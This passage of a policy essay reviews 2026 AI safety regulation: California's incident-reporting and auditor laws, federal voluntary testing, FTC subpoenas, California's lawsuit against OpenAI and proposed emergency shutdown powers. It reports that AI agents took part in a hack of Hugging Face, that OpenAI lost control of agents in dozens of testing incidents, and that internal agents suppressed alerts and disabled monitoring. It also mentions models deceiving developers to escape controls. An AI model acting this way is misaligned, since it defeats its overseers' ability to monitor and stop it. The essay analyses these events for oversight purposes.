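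The law's incident-reporting requirement covers less. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face met either description. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to propose stronger rules, including wider reporting of losses of control.

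In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace defends SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act before they understand the risks, but they may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies report.

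Verification is less developed. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It leaves basic questions open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the answers. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser now works at OpenAI.

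It is too early to tell how much the law has changed what companies disclose. Before it took effect, a Stanford group found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents and that average transparency scores had fallen over the previous year. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code. OpenAI says the document applies relevant parts of its existing Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations. It may help officials find what they need, but it doesn't give them an independent check.

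### Auditors

California began to regulate such checks in September 2026 with two laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, from 2029, AB 1405 will bar auditors from assessing whether an AI company's controls comply with state law unless they register with the state. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement. Each report must describe the audit's limits as well as its results.

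The second law, SB 813, creates a higher grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation, which must show the state that it has expertise in AI risk. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but legal protection gives them an incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that its developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This leaves courts to decide how much protection a good audit provides, and whether a superficial one provides any.

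Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act does not, but it gives a government office responsibility for assessing large developers and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. An audit under such a law may therefore show that a company followed its framework, but not that the framework was good enough.

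An auditor that depends on developers for work also has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Newsom's experts suggest that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. An assigned auditor would not have to please a developer to get the next job, but it would still need the developer's cooperation to understand the developer's systems.

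### Voluntary rules in Washington

The US federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finished the testing framework by early August but had not published it by mid-September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process productive.

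This arrangement applies to models that a company is about to release, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Customers also cannot tell whether a model passed, because they don't know the tests or the standard.

Dean Ball, who had earlier argued alongside Ketan Ramakrishnan for regulating developers as companies, thinks the order was voluntary in name only. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he writes that the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, and that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He calls this de facto licensing with requirements that nobody knew. He argues that without a standard for when a model is safe enough, officials will refuse every request for a general release.

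Ball works at OpenAI, which had a model at stake, although he wrote in a personal capacity. His prediction of constant refusal has not held up well, since Anthropic later offered newer versions of Fable to all users and OpenAI began a general release of Astra in September. His complaint about the missing standard is stronger, because if officials restrict a model and later allow its successors without publishing their reasons, other developers cannot learn what evidence would satisfy them.

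On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Because these promises attach to the organisation, they could cover internal deployment and the handling of alarms, which the June order doesn't cover. But no one can enforce them in court. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the accord as part of a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

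Some developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment on 12 September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could examine training records and internal use, which tests of a finished model cannot cover. Assessors have since started work at OpenAI, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents at Anthropic.

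These pledges leave the company in charge of access. Martino Lena points out that only days before Amodei's announcement, Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AISI pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but no outsider could have required it to change either one. Two governments have considered making access less dependent on the company. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, and Newsom asked his experts whether California's verification organisations could work on site.

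### Safety statements as claims to consumers

American consumer law lets officials challenge a safety claim even where no AI law does. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each demand is more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, and the agency plans to question senior executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

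The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices, and a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. These rules could apply to a claim that is accurate but incomplete. For example, an advertisement citing OpenAI's 99.79% figure for prompt injections might mislead customers if it left out the results for persistent attackers.

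They fit a system card less well. Few consumers read one, and OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that a rating such as "low" is an expert opinion. The FTC could avoid some of these difficulties by arguing that a company's precautions were unfair to consumers, regardless of what the company said. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers who instruct agents in a cybersecurity test should be liable for harm if the test leads to a hack.

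California has gone further by suing OpenAI. On 16 November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, accused the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. The first claim uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second alleges that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a doctrine that covers harm to a community's shared rights. Neither claim relies directly on SB 53.

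Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may have been minor, but the public learned the larger number through the state's investigation rather than OpenAI's own disclosures.

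The lawsuit also covers internal deployment. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and says it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

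The state is seeking $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to its practices. A single order could cover monitoring, staffing and test environments.

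Other states have sued OpenAI over ordinary use of ChatGPT. Florida's Attorney General, for instance, alleges that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while the product encouraged self-harm and violence. These cases concern a different kind of danger, but a court may have to decide what a general promise of safety means to the people who hear it.

### Disclosure or stronger powers

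By early December 2026, no regulator had publicly tested a frontier developer's safety claim and ruled it false. The Commission had found that the companies' documents disclosed too little. American officials had restricted models without publishing a standard. California had asked a court to find OpenAI's statements deceptive, but the court had not ruled. Government institutes such as AISI test models and sometimes contradict a developer's results, but AISI can't order a company to change anything.

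Supporters of disclosure consider this a reasonable stage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that reports and incident records let legislators build rules around demonstrated risks, while rigid technical requirements or approval before release would leave less room to experiment. AEI adds that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Two difficulties described earlier support their view. Model versions now change within weeks, and developers are still learning how to test for evaluation awareness, so a test written into law this year could soon measure the wrong thing.

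Disclosure works only if the developer knows what happened and reports it fully. Newsom likens self-regulation by the companies to the fox guarding the henhouse. His experts' recommendations, released on 18 November, would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The testing would cover even models that a company never releases. Verification organisations would give the state their unredacted findings, so developers would not have the control over publication that OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

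The experts would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. This would have made little difference after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July, a day after finding the first evidence. A shorter deadline would help only if the law also made clear that an event like June's security alert counts as an incident.

Their best-known proposal would let officials shut down a model in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers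 would also have to show in advance that they could stop their models.

That demonstration may prove more useful than the power to order a shutdown. Officials can use that power only after someone tells them about the danger, and in July nobody at OpenAI knew about it in time. An order to a developer also would not stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A tested way to stop a model would help the company's own staff, who will usually be the first to know of a danger.

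None of this is binding yet. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

In his account of the federal restrictions, Ball warns that stronger powers can go wrong. Officials who can block a release but have no published standard may act arbitrarily, and a government that lacks technical staff may not be able to write a good standard quickly. He also argues that developers need experience with real users to improve their safeguards, and that a long delay would keep them from getting it.

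This objection applies mainly to the power to approve models. An official deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a standard, and no government has published one. An inspector checking whether a company reported 27 incidents or 80, or whether anyone had authority to stop a test, needs only access to the company's records and staff. Legislators could grant that access now, and the inspectors' findings would help legislators decide whether to require approval later.
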